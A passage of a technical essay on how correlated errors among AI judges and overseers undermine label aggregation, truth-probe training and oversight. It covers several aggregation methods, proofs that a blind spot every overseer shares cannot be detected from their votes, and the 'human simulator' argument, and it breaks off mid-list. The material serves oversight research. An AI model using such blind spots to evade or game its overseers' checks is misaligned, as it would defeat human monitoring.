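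How often every model gets a question wrong depends heavily on the question's format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen found that none of 130 multiple-choice questions fooled every model. When 18 models had to answer without options, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions. Part of the difference is probably luck, because with four options and 52 models, at least one model will usually guess the right letter. True/false claims are even easier to guess, so an all-wrong rate near zero on them would be little evidence of how well the overseers understand the claims.

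The average correlation did not reflect these differences. It was 0.25 on the multiple-choice science questions, with no joint failures, and 0.27 on the programming problems, where all the models failed together on 8%. A low correlation between models from different families is therefore weak evidence that they rarely fail together. Suppose nine overseers are all wrong on 2% of claims and err independently on 20% of the rest. Their average correlation is 0.07, and they count as 5.7 effective votes. But independent overseers with the same accuracy would all be wrong on about one claim in a million, rather than 2%.

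### Where the shared errors come from

Overseers with nothing else in common will still err more often on harder claims, which makes their errors correlated. On MNLI, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that difficulty explained only 7% of the gap to independent voting with three difficulty levels and 14% with ten. On the other datasets, it explained at most about a third. These figures may be too low, because the paper measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and some items are easy for people but hard for AI models. Goel and colleagues measured difficulty differently and also found that it had little effect on similarity.

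People most often attribute correlated errors to shared training data, but the evidence for this is indirect. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different families. Most of the correlation therefore remains when the models come from different developers. In the panel of nine judges, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. Developers train on much of the same public text, which could explain this pattern, but none of these studies varied the training data to test that explanation.

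A company's name is evidently a poor guide to how different its model is. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead measured how much structure two models' answers to open-ended prompts share, based on how well the answers compress together after correcting for length and character frequency. Among 38 models, pairs that shared less structure gave the same wrong answers less often on ten benchmarks. The relationship was modest, but panels of five models chosen for this diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than panels of similar ability. The comparison needs no true labels, so it could help choose overseers for hard claims.

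Shared instructions may also contribute to the correlation. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels left the nine judges' effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. These results show that no particular wording caused the correlation. But all nine judges received the same new prompt in each test, so we don't know whether giving each judge different instructions would reduce it.

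Liu's inspection of individual errors gives the clearest picture of how overseers come to agree on a wrong answer. A panel of four models from different families gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 GPQA questions. In two cases the panel was right and the grader had failed to recognise the format. The other four look like shared conventions or assumptions:

- In a chemistry problem, all four models gave an enthalpy of formation per mole, while the reference answer gave the same quantity per gram.
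- All four linked an absorption line to the hydrogen line at 21 cm, the usual association, but the reference answer was the cold atomic interstellar medium.
- In a problem about a particle accelerator, all four counted the accelerating phase in the same way and arrived at 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.
- All four identified the product of a reaction but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure.

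The first and last of these are arguably disputes about how to interpret the question. The accelerator problem is closer to a shared blind spot, because arithmetic slips would have produced four different numbers. Liu found almost no unanimous errors on competition mathematics, so the panel's blind spots seem to depend heavily on the subject.

Models can share large errors even when they visibly disagree. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, had six language models answer survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries, and compared the results with real surveys. All six models shared 58% of the error variance, and this shared part could not be detected from their disagreement.

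### Whether people do better

The panel of AI judges appears to have fewer effective votes than the human annotators, who had 5.8 on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. But the calculation favours the human annotators because it uses ten labels drawn for each item from the pool of 100, as if annotators were interchangeable. Each simulated annotator is therefore a mixture of all the real ones, so a habit that some annotators have on every item disappears.

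The answer treated as correct was also the majority of the same 100 labels, so an error that most annotators make counts as correct. In an old puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. If most annotators said 10 cents, this method would record 10 cents as the truth and count the people who solved the puzzle as wrong. A panel could therefore share a serious blind spot and still get a high effective number of votes.

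There is reason to expect people to share errors. Goel and colleagues cite research that found that human annotators have some of the familiar biases of AI judges, such as favouring longer texts. Experts can also share an error for decades, as physicists did when they believed in the aether.

The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that adding people to the panel would have exposed many of the errors that the nine AI judges shared. The human majority defined the correct answers, so whenever the judges shared an error, most people (or at least the largest group of them) had answered correctly. There is less reason to expect that adding people would help on claims that people also find hard.

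## Aggregation methods that allow for correlated errors

Correlated errors make a panel equivalent to fewer independent overseers, and they also distort estimates of each overseer's reliability. In the earlier example, A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and half of the claims are true. If B and C err independently, both are wrong on 6% of the claims. If both are instead wrong on 12%, with their accuracies unchanged, the correlation between their errors is 0.33, a little below the average among the nine AI judges on MNLI.

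B and C now agree on 74% of the claims, so the average product of their votes rises from 0.24 to 0.48. The products for A and B (0.48) and for A and C (0.32) stay the same. The triple formula gives

b_A² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.48 = 0.32

b_B² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.32 = 0.72

b_C² = 0.32 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.32

These values correspond to accuracies of 0.78, 0.92 and 0.78. A falls from first place to a tie for last, and B moves to the top. More claims wouldn't help, and nothing in the votes looks wrong, because an independent panel with accuracies of 0.78, 0.92 and 0.78 would produce exactly the same voting patterns. The mistake carries over to the labels:

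| Votes | Probability of truth, assuming independence | Correct probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three accept | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A and B accept, C rejects | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| A and C accept, B rejects | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| B and C accept, A rejects | 0.92 | 0.36 |

When B and C outvote A, the claim is probably false, yet a probe would train on a label of 0.92. The majority vote and the Dawid–Skene labels are each right on 85.4% of the claims. Always following A's vote would be right on 90%, the best any rule can do with these votes.

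Labelers' errors are most correlated when the labelers are copies of each other. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) took a real set of labelers and added copies of one that answers at random. As the number of copies grew, a model that assumed the labelers' errors were independent became more confident that the random labeler was accurate.

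### Groups that rely on a common source

B and C could share errors by looking claims up on the same website. Suppose the website is right 85.4% of the time, B reports its verdict correctly 92.4% of the time and C 78.3%, and their reporting errors are independent. B's overall accuracy is then 0.854 × 0.924 + 0.146 × 0.076 = 0.80, C's is 0.70, and both are wrong on 12% of the claims, as in the example. This also explains the triple formula's odd results. Its estimates, 92% for B and 78% for both A and C, are the rates at which each overseer agrees with the website rather than with the truth.

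*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya et al., 2015) models such sources. Each overseer belongs to one group, and each group has a hidden yes/no variable that corresponds to the website. The truth influences an overseer's vote only through that variable. The hidden variables are independent of each other given the truth, and the members of a group vote independently given their group's variable.

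The first task is to find the groups. For overseers in different groups, the covariance of two votes is a product of one number per overseer, as in the standard model. Any four overseers i, j, k and l from four different groups therefore satisfy

C_ij · C_kl − C_il · C_kj = 0

Suppose an independent overseer D with an accuracy of 0.75 joins the panel. Multiplying the product for A and B by the product for C and D gives 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.096. Multiplying the product for B and C by the product for A and D should give the same number, but it gives 0.48 × 0.40 = 0.192. For each pair of overseers, Jaffe and colleagues add up the sizes of these discrepancies over all choices of the other two. A high total suggests that the pair shares a source. A clustering algorithm then uses the totals to group the overseers. It tries every possible number of groups and keeps the grouping that best reproduces the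 covariances.

The rest of the model can be fitted by applying any method for independent overseers twice. The first round treats each group's hidden variable as the true label, and estimates the members' error rates and the variable's value on each claim. The second round treats these values as the votes of a smaller panel, with one member per group, and estimates the truth from them. This round needs at least three groups, for the same reason that the standard method needs three overseers. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* also describes this grouped version for collider data.

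Jaffe and colleagues tested the method on a public competition to detect cancer mutations, in which about a hundred programs from different laboratories had each classified more than 100,000 instances. The table gives the balanced error (100% minus the balanced accuracy), in percent:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 2.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Independence, estimated accuracies | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
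| Independence, true accuracies | 1.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Hidden groups | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Best single program | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Using the true accuracies made no difference here, because the independence model lost accuracy by counting related votes as separate evidence. The groups were also useful for choosing a small panel. Five programs from five different groups had balanced errors of 2.0, 2.8 and 2.5 under a simple vote, compared with 2.3, 4.1 and 2.9 for the five that the independence model rated highest.

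In simulations with 20 classifiers, one group shared a source and all the others were independent. The method came close to the best possible accuracy when the group had six or fewer members. Beyond that size, it increasingly failed to recover the groups, so it worked best when most classifiers were independent.

### Difficulty as a shared cause

Other models assume that overseers make the same errors because some claims are harder than others. In GLAD (Whitehill et al., 2009), the probability that overseer j labels claim i correctly is σ(αⱼβᵢ), where αⱼ is the overseer's ability and βᵢ, which is always positive, is how easy the claim is. EM estimates both along with the true labels. On the hardest claims, βᵢ is close to zero and even a good overseer is right only about half the time. Because βᵢ can't be negative, GLAD can't represent claims that good overseers usually get wrong.

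*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* analyses a model that allows for correlated errors. In a simple version, every overseer labels a claim correctly with probability σ(a + λz), where z is a hidden number drawn once per claim from a standard normal distribution. With a = 1 and λ = 1, overseers are right about 70% of the time on average. But z is below −1 for 16% of the claims, and most overseers get those wrong.

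Suppose a very large panel votes and a share s accepts the claim. Either the claim is true and z has one value, or it is false and z has another. Comparing how common those two values are gives

ln [P(true | votes) / P(false | votes)] = ln [π / (1 − π)] + 2 ln [s / (1 − s)]

If half of all claims are true and 60% of the panel accepts a given claim, the probability that it is true is 0.69. A model that assumed independent errors would put that probability at almost 1 after a thousand votes.

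The two models differ only in confidence when true and false claims are equally common, but their labels also differ when 90% of the claims are true. In that case, a claim that only 30% of the panel accepts still has a 0.62 probability of being true, because hard true claims are more common than false ones. The independence model labels it false, because with enough votes the prior no longer affects its label. Overall, it mislabels 15.9% of the claims, however many overseers vote. The correct rule mislabels 7.0%, and labelling every claim "true" would mislabel 10%.

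Choosing the correct rule requires knowing how difficulty is distributed. If 30% of the panel accepts a claim, the conclusion that it is probably a hard true claim depends on the assumption that z is normally distributed, as well as on the votes.

### Learning which overseers depend on each other

Other methods look for the dependent pairs directly. Most of this work comes from weak supervision, where developers write many short labeling rules instead of labeling data by hand. A rule might label two people as married if the word "married" appears between their names. Rules often overlap. Bach and colleagues describe an application in which every rule about the words of a sentence had a nearly identical rule about their dictionary forms, and this overlap noticeably hurt the results.

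Their model codes votes and the true label as +1 and −1 and gives a vote pattern a probability proportional to

exp( Σ θⱼ · y · vⱼ + Σ θⱼₖ · [vⱼ = vₖ] )

where the bracket is 1 if rules j and k agree and 0 otherwise. The weight θⱼ reflects the accuracy of rule j, and θⱼₖ is zero if j and k are independent given the truth. To find the pairs that matter, the algorithm predicts each rule's vote from all the other votes, averaging over the two possible true labels. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of the θⱼₖ to zero, and the pairs that remain count as dependent. For 100 rules this takes 15 seconds, whereas estimating all possible correlations at once takes over 40 minutes.

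Accounting for the dependent pairs that the algorithm learned raised F1 scores by 0.6, 1.3 and 2.6 points on three tasks of extracting facts from documents. F1 combines missed and false detections into one score out of 100. The gain was largest for a set of 233 rules for finding disease names, in which the algorithm identified 315 dependent pairs.

Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, use the inverse of the covariance table instead. If the table included the true label as an extra column, its inverse would contain a zero for every pair of labelers who are independent given the truth and the other labelers. With few dependent pairs, most entries would be zero. Leaving out the true label subtracts a rank-one table, like the one behind the spectral method earlier, and fills in the zeros:

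inverse covariance of the votes = sparse table − rank-one table

The algorithm splits the left-hand side into these two parts, and the nonzero entries of the sparse table are the dependencies.

The split isn't always unique, because a table with a single nonzero entry is both sparse and rank one. Varma and colleagues prove that the split is unique if the number of labelers is at least 41 · d² times a factor that grows when labelers differ in accuracy or in how strongly they correlate. The variable d is the largest number of others that any one labeler depends on. Even in the best case, a panel with one dependent pair needs 41 members for this guarantee. Smaller panels may still have a unique split, but a panel of nine AI judges is far too small for the guarantee to apply.

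The method improved on the independence model by between 2.2 and 4.6 F1 points on four tasks. On X-rays of bone tumours, it found two groups of three labelers, one using the sharpness of the tumour's edge and the other its shape, and the score rose from 67.3 to 72.0. It also gained 4.4 points on a task with only three labelers by treating two of them as dependent. This is surprising, because the votes of three labelers leave no extra equations for working out which ones depend on each other. The algorithm's bias toward sparse solutions probably determined the choice, which worked well in this case.

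*Inferring Generative Model Structure with Static Analysis* (2017) identifies some dependencies between rules from their program code, without using any votes. This scored 3.8 F1 points higher than standard structure learning. AI judges have no such code to inspect, and knowing who developed each judge is a poor substitute.

### Hidden confounders

If every overseer favours long answers, a list of dependent pairs would have to include every pair. A simpler model adds a second hidden variable that affects all the overseers. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) calls such a variable a confounder and estimates it along with each item's quality.

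For yes/no labels, the method treats claims as a mixture of four classes, which combine true or false with, for example, long or short. It uses a sparse table like the one in the previous method to find three groups of overseers whose votes are independent between groups once both variables are known. It then multiplies the three groups' votes together, averages the products, and decomposes the averages as in the spectral start for EM, but into four parts instead of two. This gives the size of each class and how often each overseer accepts claims in it.

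Someone still has to decide which two classes contain the true claims. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest shared variation in the panel's judgments, so they treat the two classes with the highest weighted acceptance rates as true. This assumption can fail. Suppose each overseer accepts 95% of confidently worded true claims, 80% of confidently worded false ones, 60% of plain true ones and 10% of plain false ones. If the four classes are equally common, each overseer is right 66% of the time. But the two confidently worded classes have the highest acceptance rates, so the method would label claims by their wording. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt.

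They tested the method with panels of 11 to 20 small language models. On six datasets with yes/no labels or preferences, accuracy in percent was:

| | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | CARE, four classes | CARE, covariances only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 56.4 | 58.0 |
| Civil Comments | 69.1 | 73.5 | 69.5 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| PKU, better answer | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.7 | 77.9 | 69.1 |
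| PKU, safer answer | 69.8 | 54.8 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| SHP | 62.6 | 61.2 | 64.4 | 69.5 | 54.3 |
| Summaries | 60.0 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 81.4 | 69.5 |

The four-class version beat all seven older methods on every dataset except the one about safer answers, where MACE reached 73.5%. The last column shows a simpler version for continuous scores, which extracts several factors from the covariances and treats the strongest as quality. This version did worse than majority vote on three of the six datasets, and without true labels nobody could tell in advance which version to trust. On six datasets with numerical scores, the simpler version had the lowest error every time. The paper's headline error reduction of 26.8% is relative to majority vote on one of these datasets. Relative to the best older method there, the reduction was about 8%.

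The hidden factors sometimes have a plausible meaning. In a set of peer reviews, the strongest confounder had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. Zhao and colleagues also gave the judges worthless answers consisting of a stock phrase or a single character, which AI judges often accept. Their method reduced the rate of false acceptance from 67% under majority vote to zero for "Thought process:", and from 56% to 37% for "Solution".

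### Couplings between pairs of votes

The Ising model in physics describes magnets whose atoms tend to line up with one another. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* uses it to describe judges whose votes line up. With votes coded as 1 and 0, the probability of a voting pattern on claims with true label y is proportional to

exp( Σ hⱼ · vⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖ · vⱼ · vₖ )

where the second sum runs over all pairs. The number hⱼ controls how readily judge j accepts, and a positive coupling Wⱼₖ makes j and k accept together more often. If the couplings are the same for true and false claims, they cancel in Bayes' rule and the best rule is still a weighted vote, though with different weights. If they differ, the best rule also has a weight for each pair of judges who both accept.

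The model can represent much of what the earlier ones do. For example, the paper shows that shared difficulty with only a weak effect looks almost the same as couplings in which each Wⱼₖ is the product of one number for judge j and one for judge k.

One of the paper's theorems shows that assuming independence can cause errors that no number of judges will remove, even when every judge's exact error rates are known. Suppose half of the claims are true. On false claims, 30% of a huge panel accepts. On 90% of true claims, 93% of the panel accepts, but on the other 10% the judges mislead each other and only 7% accepts. Each judge accepts 84% of true claims and 30% of false ones, which is well above chance. A rule that assumes independence compares the 7% acceptance with these two averages and labels the claim false. It is wrong on 5% of all claims, and adding judges doesn't change that. The correct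 rule makes no mistakes in the limit, because only true claims ever have 7% acceptance.

The theorem describes what a rule could achieve if the whole model were known. In this example, the votes would form three clusters, at 7%, 30% and 93%, and the clusters alone don't indicate that the two outer ones belong to the same class. The paper doesn't establish whether its fitting method would find the correct rule.

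Fitting the model exactly is slow for large panels because the probabilities must add up to 1 over all 2^K vote patterns for K judges. The paper instead uses EM with an approximation that predicts each judge's vote from the others' votes, so each round amounts to a set of logistic regressions. With three judges, the version with separate couplings for true and false claims has 13 unknowns, but the vote patterns have only 7 free frequencies. With five judges there are 31 of each, which is just enough, and with six there are 43 unknowns and 63 frequencies.

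The tests used six judges: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, gpt-oss-120b, two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-R1. They judged whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is factually correct.

| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Same couplings for both classes | 88% | 77% | 64% |
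| Separate couplings | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Gains of seven or eight points over a weighted vote are much larger than any the aggregation methods achieved on the panel of nine judges. They may be somewhat inflated, since the researchers tuned the method's settings by hand for best performance, which probably required the true labels. The comparison also leaves out the best single judge, which was hard to beat in the study of nine judges.

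### Measuring the shared cause

All of these methods try to infer a shared cause from the votes. If the cause is measurable, such as length or wording, one can include it in the model directly. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) assumes that at least three labelers are independent given the true label and the observed features of the text. Error rates can then vary from text to text, and labelers can share errors as long as the features capture the reason.

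The panel that falls for confident wording shows how much this can help. Among the confident claims, each overseer accepts 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, and errs independently of the others. Among the plain claims, the rates are 90% and 10%, and the errors are again independent. Running the three-overseer calculation separately on each set therefore recovers all the rates correctly. By the fourth-power rule from earlier, the calculation needs roughly 50 times as many confident claims as plain ones, because the difference between the rates of accepting true and false claims is only 0.3 for confident claims, compared with 0.8 for plain ones.

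Real texts have too many features to be sorted into sets. Egami and Shin instead represent each text by an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a language model, and estimate how error rates vary with the embedding. They want an accurate regression, for instance of how a politician's tone affects some outcome, so they add a correction that keeps errors in the estimated rates from distorting it. To make the assumption more plausible, they also recommend using models from different families and drawing a different prompt at random for each.

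Egami and Shin's method avoids the ambiguity that affects crowd layers with feature-dependent error rates, because it also uses the agreement among three labelers on similar texts.

For a truth probe, it would be better to condition on a few suspected causes of correlated errors, such as length, style and topic, than on the activations. If the activations separate true claims from false ones well, nearly all claims with similar activations have the same true label, so π(1 − π) is close to zero and there is almost no covariance for the method to use. Any cause that is left out will still bias the results.

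### Several explanations for the same votes

Different models of dependence can fit the same votes equally well but imply different accuracies. Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 that, for medical tests, a wrong model of the dependence between tests biases the estimated error rates, and that with few tests, comparing the models' fit may not reveal which one is wrong.

The panel of A, B, C and D is an example. B and C shared a website, and the discrepancy between 0.192 and 0.096 showed that some pair was dependent. The same discrepancy would appear if A and D were the ones sharing a source. Both explanations predict every voting pattern exactly equally often:

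| | B and C share a source | A and D share a source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of A | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy of B | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy of C | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy of D | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Probability of truth if only B and C accept | 0.16 | 0.90 |

The second column treats the website's answers as the truth, and the true answers as a source that A and D both consult. Adding a fifth overseer who errs independently doesn't rule this out, because A, D and the fifth overseer could all be consulting that source. The votes show that B and C form a group, but not whether that group or the other overseers are closer to the truth.

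Preferring sparse solutions would give the correct answer here, since one dependent pair is simpler than three. Adding more independent overseers strengthens that argument, because the alternative then requires dependence among more of them. The argument is weaker if most overseers depend on each other, which *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* suggests is likely for AI judges.

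Varma and colleagues point out that if the truth influences only some of the labelers, some pairs of dependency graphs cannot be distinguished with any amount of voting data. They exclude such cases by assuming that the truth directly influences every labeler.

Most of these remedies still assume some form of independence. The hidden-group model requires three groups with independent sources, and CARE requires three groups that are independent once quality and the confounder are known. Difficulty models and the method of Egami and Shin require overseers' errors to be independent once the claim's difficulty or features are fixed, while learned dependency graphs require most pairs of overseers to be independent. The Ising model is a partial exception because it allows dependence between every pair, but it assumes that these pairwise interactions explain any interaction among three votes.

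Researchers who don't want to choose among these assumptions can settle for a range of answers. Egami and Shin describe work by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer that allows any dependence between AI labelers. It bounds the share of positive items, using limits on the labelers' accuracy that come from outside the votes.

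## Why an error shared by every overseer cannot be found from their votes

Finding an error that every overseer shares requires information from outside the votes, because overseers who all make the same mistake can cast exactly the same votes as overseers who are all right.

### Relabelling the claims

Take overseers A, B and C again, with half of the claims true. Suppose a tenth of the claims, half of them true, fall into a shared blind spot, where each overseer treats true claims as they would normally treat false ones, and vice versa. Their accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the other claims, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in the blind spot.

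Now define a second label, the panel's truth. It equals the true label outside the blind spot and the opposite of the true label inside it. Measured against the panel's truth, A is right on 90% of the claims everywhere, B on 80% and C on 70%, and their errors are independent. Half of the claims are "true" by this label too. The votes therefore have exactly the same pattern as those of the original panel without a blind spot. Any method that assumes independence will fit these votes perfectly and return the wrong numbers:

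| | Estimated from the votes | Real value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of A | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy of B | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy of C | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Probability of truth if all three accept | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The algebra behind the triple formula explains why. Code votes and labels as +1 and −1, and let c be −1 in the blind spot and +1 elsewhere. A vote is then v = y · c · z, where z is −1 when the overseer departs from the panel's truth. For two overseers,

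v_A · v_B = (y · c · z_A) · (y · c · z_B) = z_A · z_B

The shared error c drops out of the product just as the true label y does. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) proves the same for any statistic that depends only on how labelers differ from one another.

This is consistent with the identifiability theorems. They prove that only one hidden label, up to swapping its two names, makes the votes independent, but not that this label is the truth.

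The size of the blind spot, like its location, cannot be found from the votes. If it covers a share s of the claims, A's real accuracy is 0.9 − 0.8s, but the votes are the same for every s. If we assume that the overseers beat chance on average, s must be less than one half, so A's accuracy could be anything from just above 0.5 to 0.9. The estimated share of true claims can also be wrong. If the blind spot covered one tenth of the claims, all of them false, and half of the rest were true, the estimate would be 55% instead of 45%.

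Adding overseers with the same blind spot doesn't correct the error they share. With three overseers, the aggregated labels are right on 82% of all claims and about 10% of those in the blind spot. With an unlimited number, the labels match the panel's truth exactly and are right on 90% of all claims, but on none of those in the blind spot.

A larger panel gives more equations than unknowns, and the extra equations can be used to check the model. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which compares tests for a genetic variant, describes the usual check with more than three tests as adding correlation terms and seeing whether the fit improves. The study found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. In the example above, the real error correlations average 0.17, but this check would also find nothing, however many overseers took part,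 and the correlations only show up in a comparison with the true labels.

In a real panel, the overseers' error rates in a blind spot are unlikely to match their accuracy rates elsewhere exactly. If the rates differ, the votes of a large enough panel may show that more than two classes of claims are needed to explain them, but not which classes contain the true claims.

Medical statisticians have long known about the problem. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for the error rates of three tests and warns that the formulas "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. Spencer, in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, notes that researchers also apply latent class models to criminal verdicts and to survey answers about drug use. Errors could easily be shared in both cases. If a judge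 and a jury hear the same false testimony and both favour conviction, their agreement makes both look accurate.

### The same limit for numerical scores

Many AI judges give scores instead of yes/no votes, but finer scores don't remove the ambiguity. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write judge j's score for an answer, after putting all judges on a common scale, as

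score = quality + bⱼ + eⱼ

where bⱼ is the judge's general leniency on that prompt and eⱼ is the judge's error on that particular answer. Now pick any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Add h to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error. Each score stays the same, and so does every difference between judges.

Suppose three judges score a long answer 7, 8 and 9, and a short answer 5, 6 and 7. The long answer could have a quality of 8 and the short one 6, with one judge always a point too strict and another a point too lenient. Or the long answer could have a quality of 6 and the short one 8, with the same differences between judges, but with all three also adding two points for length and taking two away for brevity. The scores fit both explanations, so they can't show which answer is better.

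Disagreement between judges is therefore a poor warning sign. Split each judge's error into a shared part and an individual part, all independent of one another, and suppose the individual parts have a variance of 1. The average score of nine judges then has an error variance of

(variance of the shared part) + 1/9

while the expected disagreement, the spread of the nine scores around their average, is 8/9 whatever the shared part is. If the shared part also has a variance of 1, the error variance is ten times what it would be without it, and the disagreement is the same.

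The damage grows when someone uses the scores to choose among answers, because the winner tends to be an answer the judges overrate. Suppose the judges' average leniency is zero and the errors have thin enough tails. Afrin and Shihab prove that the average score of the winner among K answers then exceeds its quality by at most √(2v · ln K) in expectation, where v is the error variance. With normally distributed errors and K = 32, this bound is 0.9 without the shared part of the error and 2.8 with it.

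An outside measurement of quality can expose an error that all the judges share, but the measurement's own noise looks exactly like such an error. Two outside measurements with unrelated errors would solve this problem, but another AI model is a doubtful choice for either. When Afrin and Shihab compared two models from different families, both kept out of their panels, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

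### A case with four AI systems

Gun's study shows how large an undetected shared error can be in practice. Four open-weight language models read selected passages from 15,600 annual filings by US companies to decide whether each filing stated a numerical threshold in a debt covenant. A debt covenant is a condition in a loan agreement, such as keeping a leverage ratio below 4. The models received the same instructions, and fixed rules turned their output into a yes or no. The four models' answers matched on about 89% of the filings.

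To check the unanimous answers, Gun had two other models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read 420 sampled filings in full. They found a threshold in 138 of the 140 filings that all four systems had marked yes, and in 16 of the 220 that all four had marked no. After weighting the sample and adding 50 misses known from a separate check, Gun estimates that 5.2% of the unanimous negatives were wrong (95% interval 2.5% to 9.2%). Of the filings that state a threshold, an estimated one in eight were missed by all four systems.

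The 16 sampled misses all had causes that the systems inherited from the pipeline:

- In eight, the clause was of a kind that Gun wanted to count but the instructions didn't ask for.
- In five, the rules for selecting passages had left the clause out.
- In two, the threshold was a formula, and the pipeline counted only plain numbers.
- In one, all four models found the clause, but it ran across a page break. Their quotations left out the page number and the running header, so a rule that checked quotations against the text rejected all four.

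Gun also fitted a Dawid–Skene model to the four sets of answers. The model estimated that each system caught 87% to 93% of the thresholds, and that a unanimous negative had a probability below 0.0001 of being wrong. The readers' estimate of that probability is more than 500 times higher. As with the nine judges on MNLI, the shared errors would be among the most confident labels in a probe's training set.

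The model fit the votes badly. Four overseers give six more equations than unknowns, so the fit can be checked, and every pair of systems voted yes together more often than the model predicted. That is a reason to distrust the independence assumption, but it doesn't show how large the shared error is or which filings it affects.

Gun then changed one rule to count thresholds found in attached loan documents as well as in the main text. This raised each system's share of positive answers by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between pairs of systems rose by at most 0.3 points. The Dawid–Skene estimate of the real share of filings with a threshold rose from about 22% to 25%, although the filings were the same. The change also reduced the measured increase in covenant thresholds between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025 from about 13 points to less than 8.

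About 5% of the unanimous negatives were wrong, or about 1% under a definition that counts only plain tests a borrower must regularly meet. Half of the sampled misses occurred because the models were asked a narrower question than Gun had in mind, which is arguably a fault in the instructions rather than the models. The effect on probe training is the same either way, because the errors are consistent. The two readers are also language models, so the 5% estimate would be too low if both overlooked a threshold.

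### What this means for a probe

A probe trained on a panel's labels also uses the activations, but these alone don't remove the limit. Relabelling the claims leaves the activations unchanged, so a joint model of activations and votes can recover the panel's truth instead of the true label, just as Dawid–Skene does.

*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves a general version of this. When error rates can vary with the item, no training method can guarantee an error below a limit proportional to the average noise rate, however much data there is. This limit remains even if the features of some items determine their labels with certainty, which is the assumption that helped crowd layers. The paper concludes that learning from noisy labels is impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

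Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, show that the location of the noise matters more than its amount. For two classes, they compare how far the noisy and true probabilities lie from one half:

signal = (P(label "true") − ½) / (P(really true) − ½), or 0 if this is negative

If claims with certain activations are true 90% of the time and 60% of them are labeled true, the signal is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. A probe can still learn to classify these claims correctly, but it needs more data. If only 40% of them are labeled true, the signal is 0, and more data only raises the probe's confidence in the wrong answer.

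When up to a share ε of claims may have too little signal, no method can guarantee an error rate less than ε/2 above the best possible one. Someone who knew which claims were affected, but not how, would get this ε/2 by flipping a coin on each of them. Training on the noisy labels as they are guarantees an excess error of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks with more data, if the classifier is flexible enough to represent the best predictor of those labels. Apart from that term, correcting for the noise can improve the guarantee by at most a factor of two, for example from 10 to 5 percentage points when the blind spot covers a tenth of claims.

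Both theorems describe the worst case, so a particular probe could still be right in the blind spot if truth is the pattern it learns most easily. The dispute about truth probes is mostly about whether to expect this.

### The reporter that imitates its labelers

The report on eliciting latent knowledge contains the best-known argument for pessimism. Christiano and colleagues compare two components that could answer questions about the diamond in the vault. One, the "direct translator", reads off what the AI's internal state implies about the diamond. The other, the "human simulator", reads off what the camera will show and works out what a person watching would conclude. Applied to a truth probe, the argument has four premises:

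1. The activations contain enough information to tell whether a claim is true.
2. They also contain enough information to tell what the overseers would say about it.
3. The training labels record what the overseers say, including their shared mistakes.
4. Training selects whatever fits the labels best.

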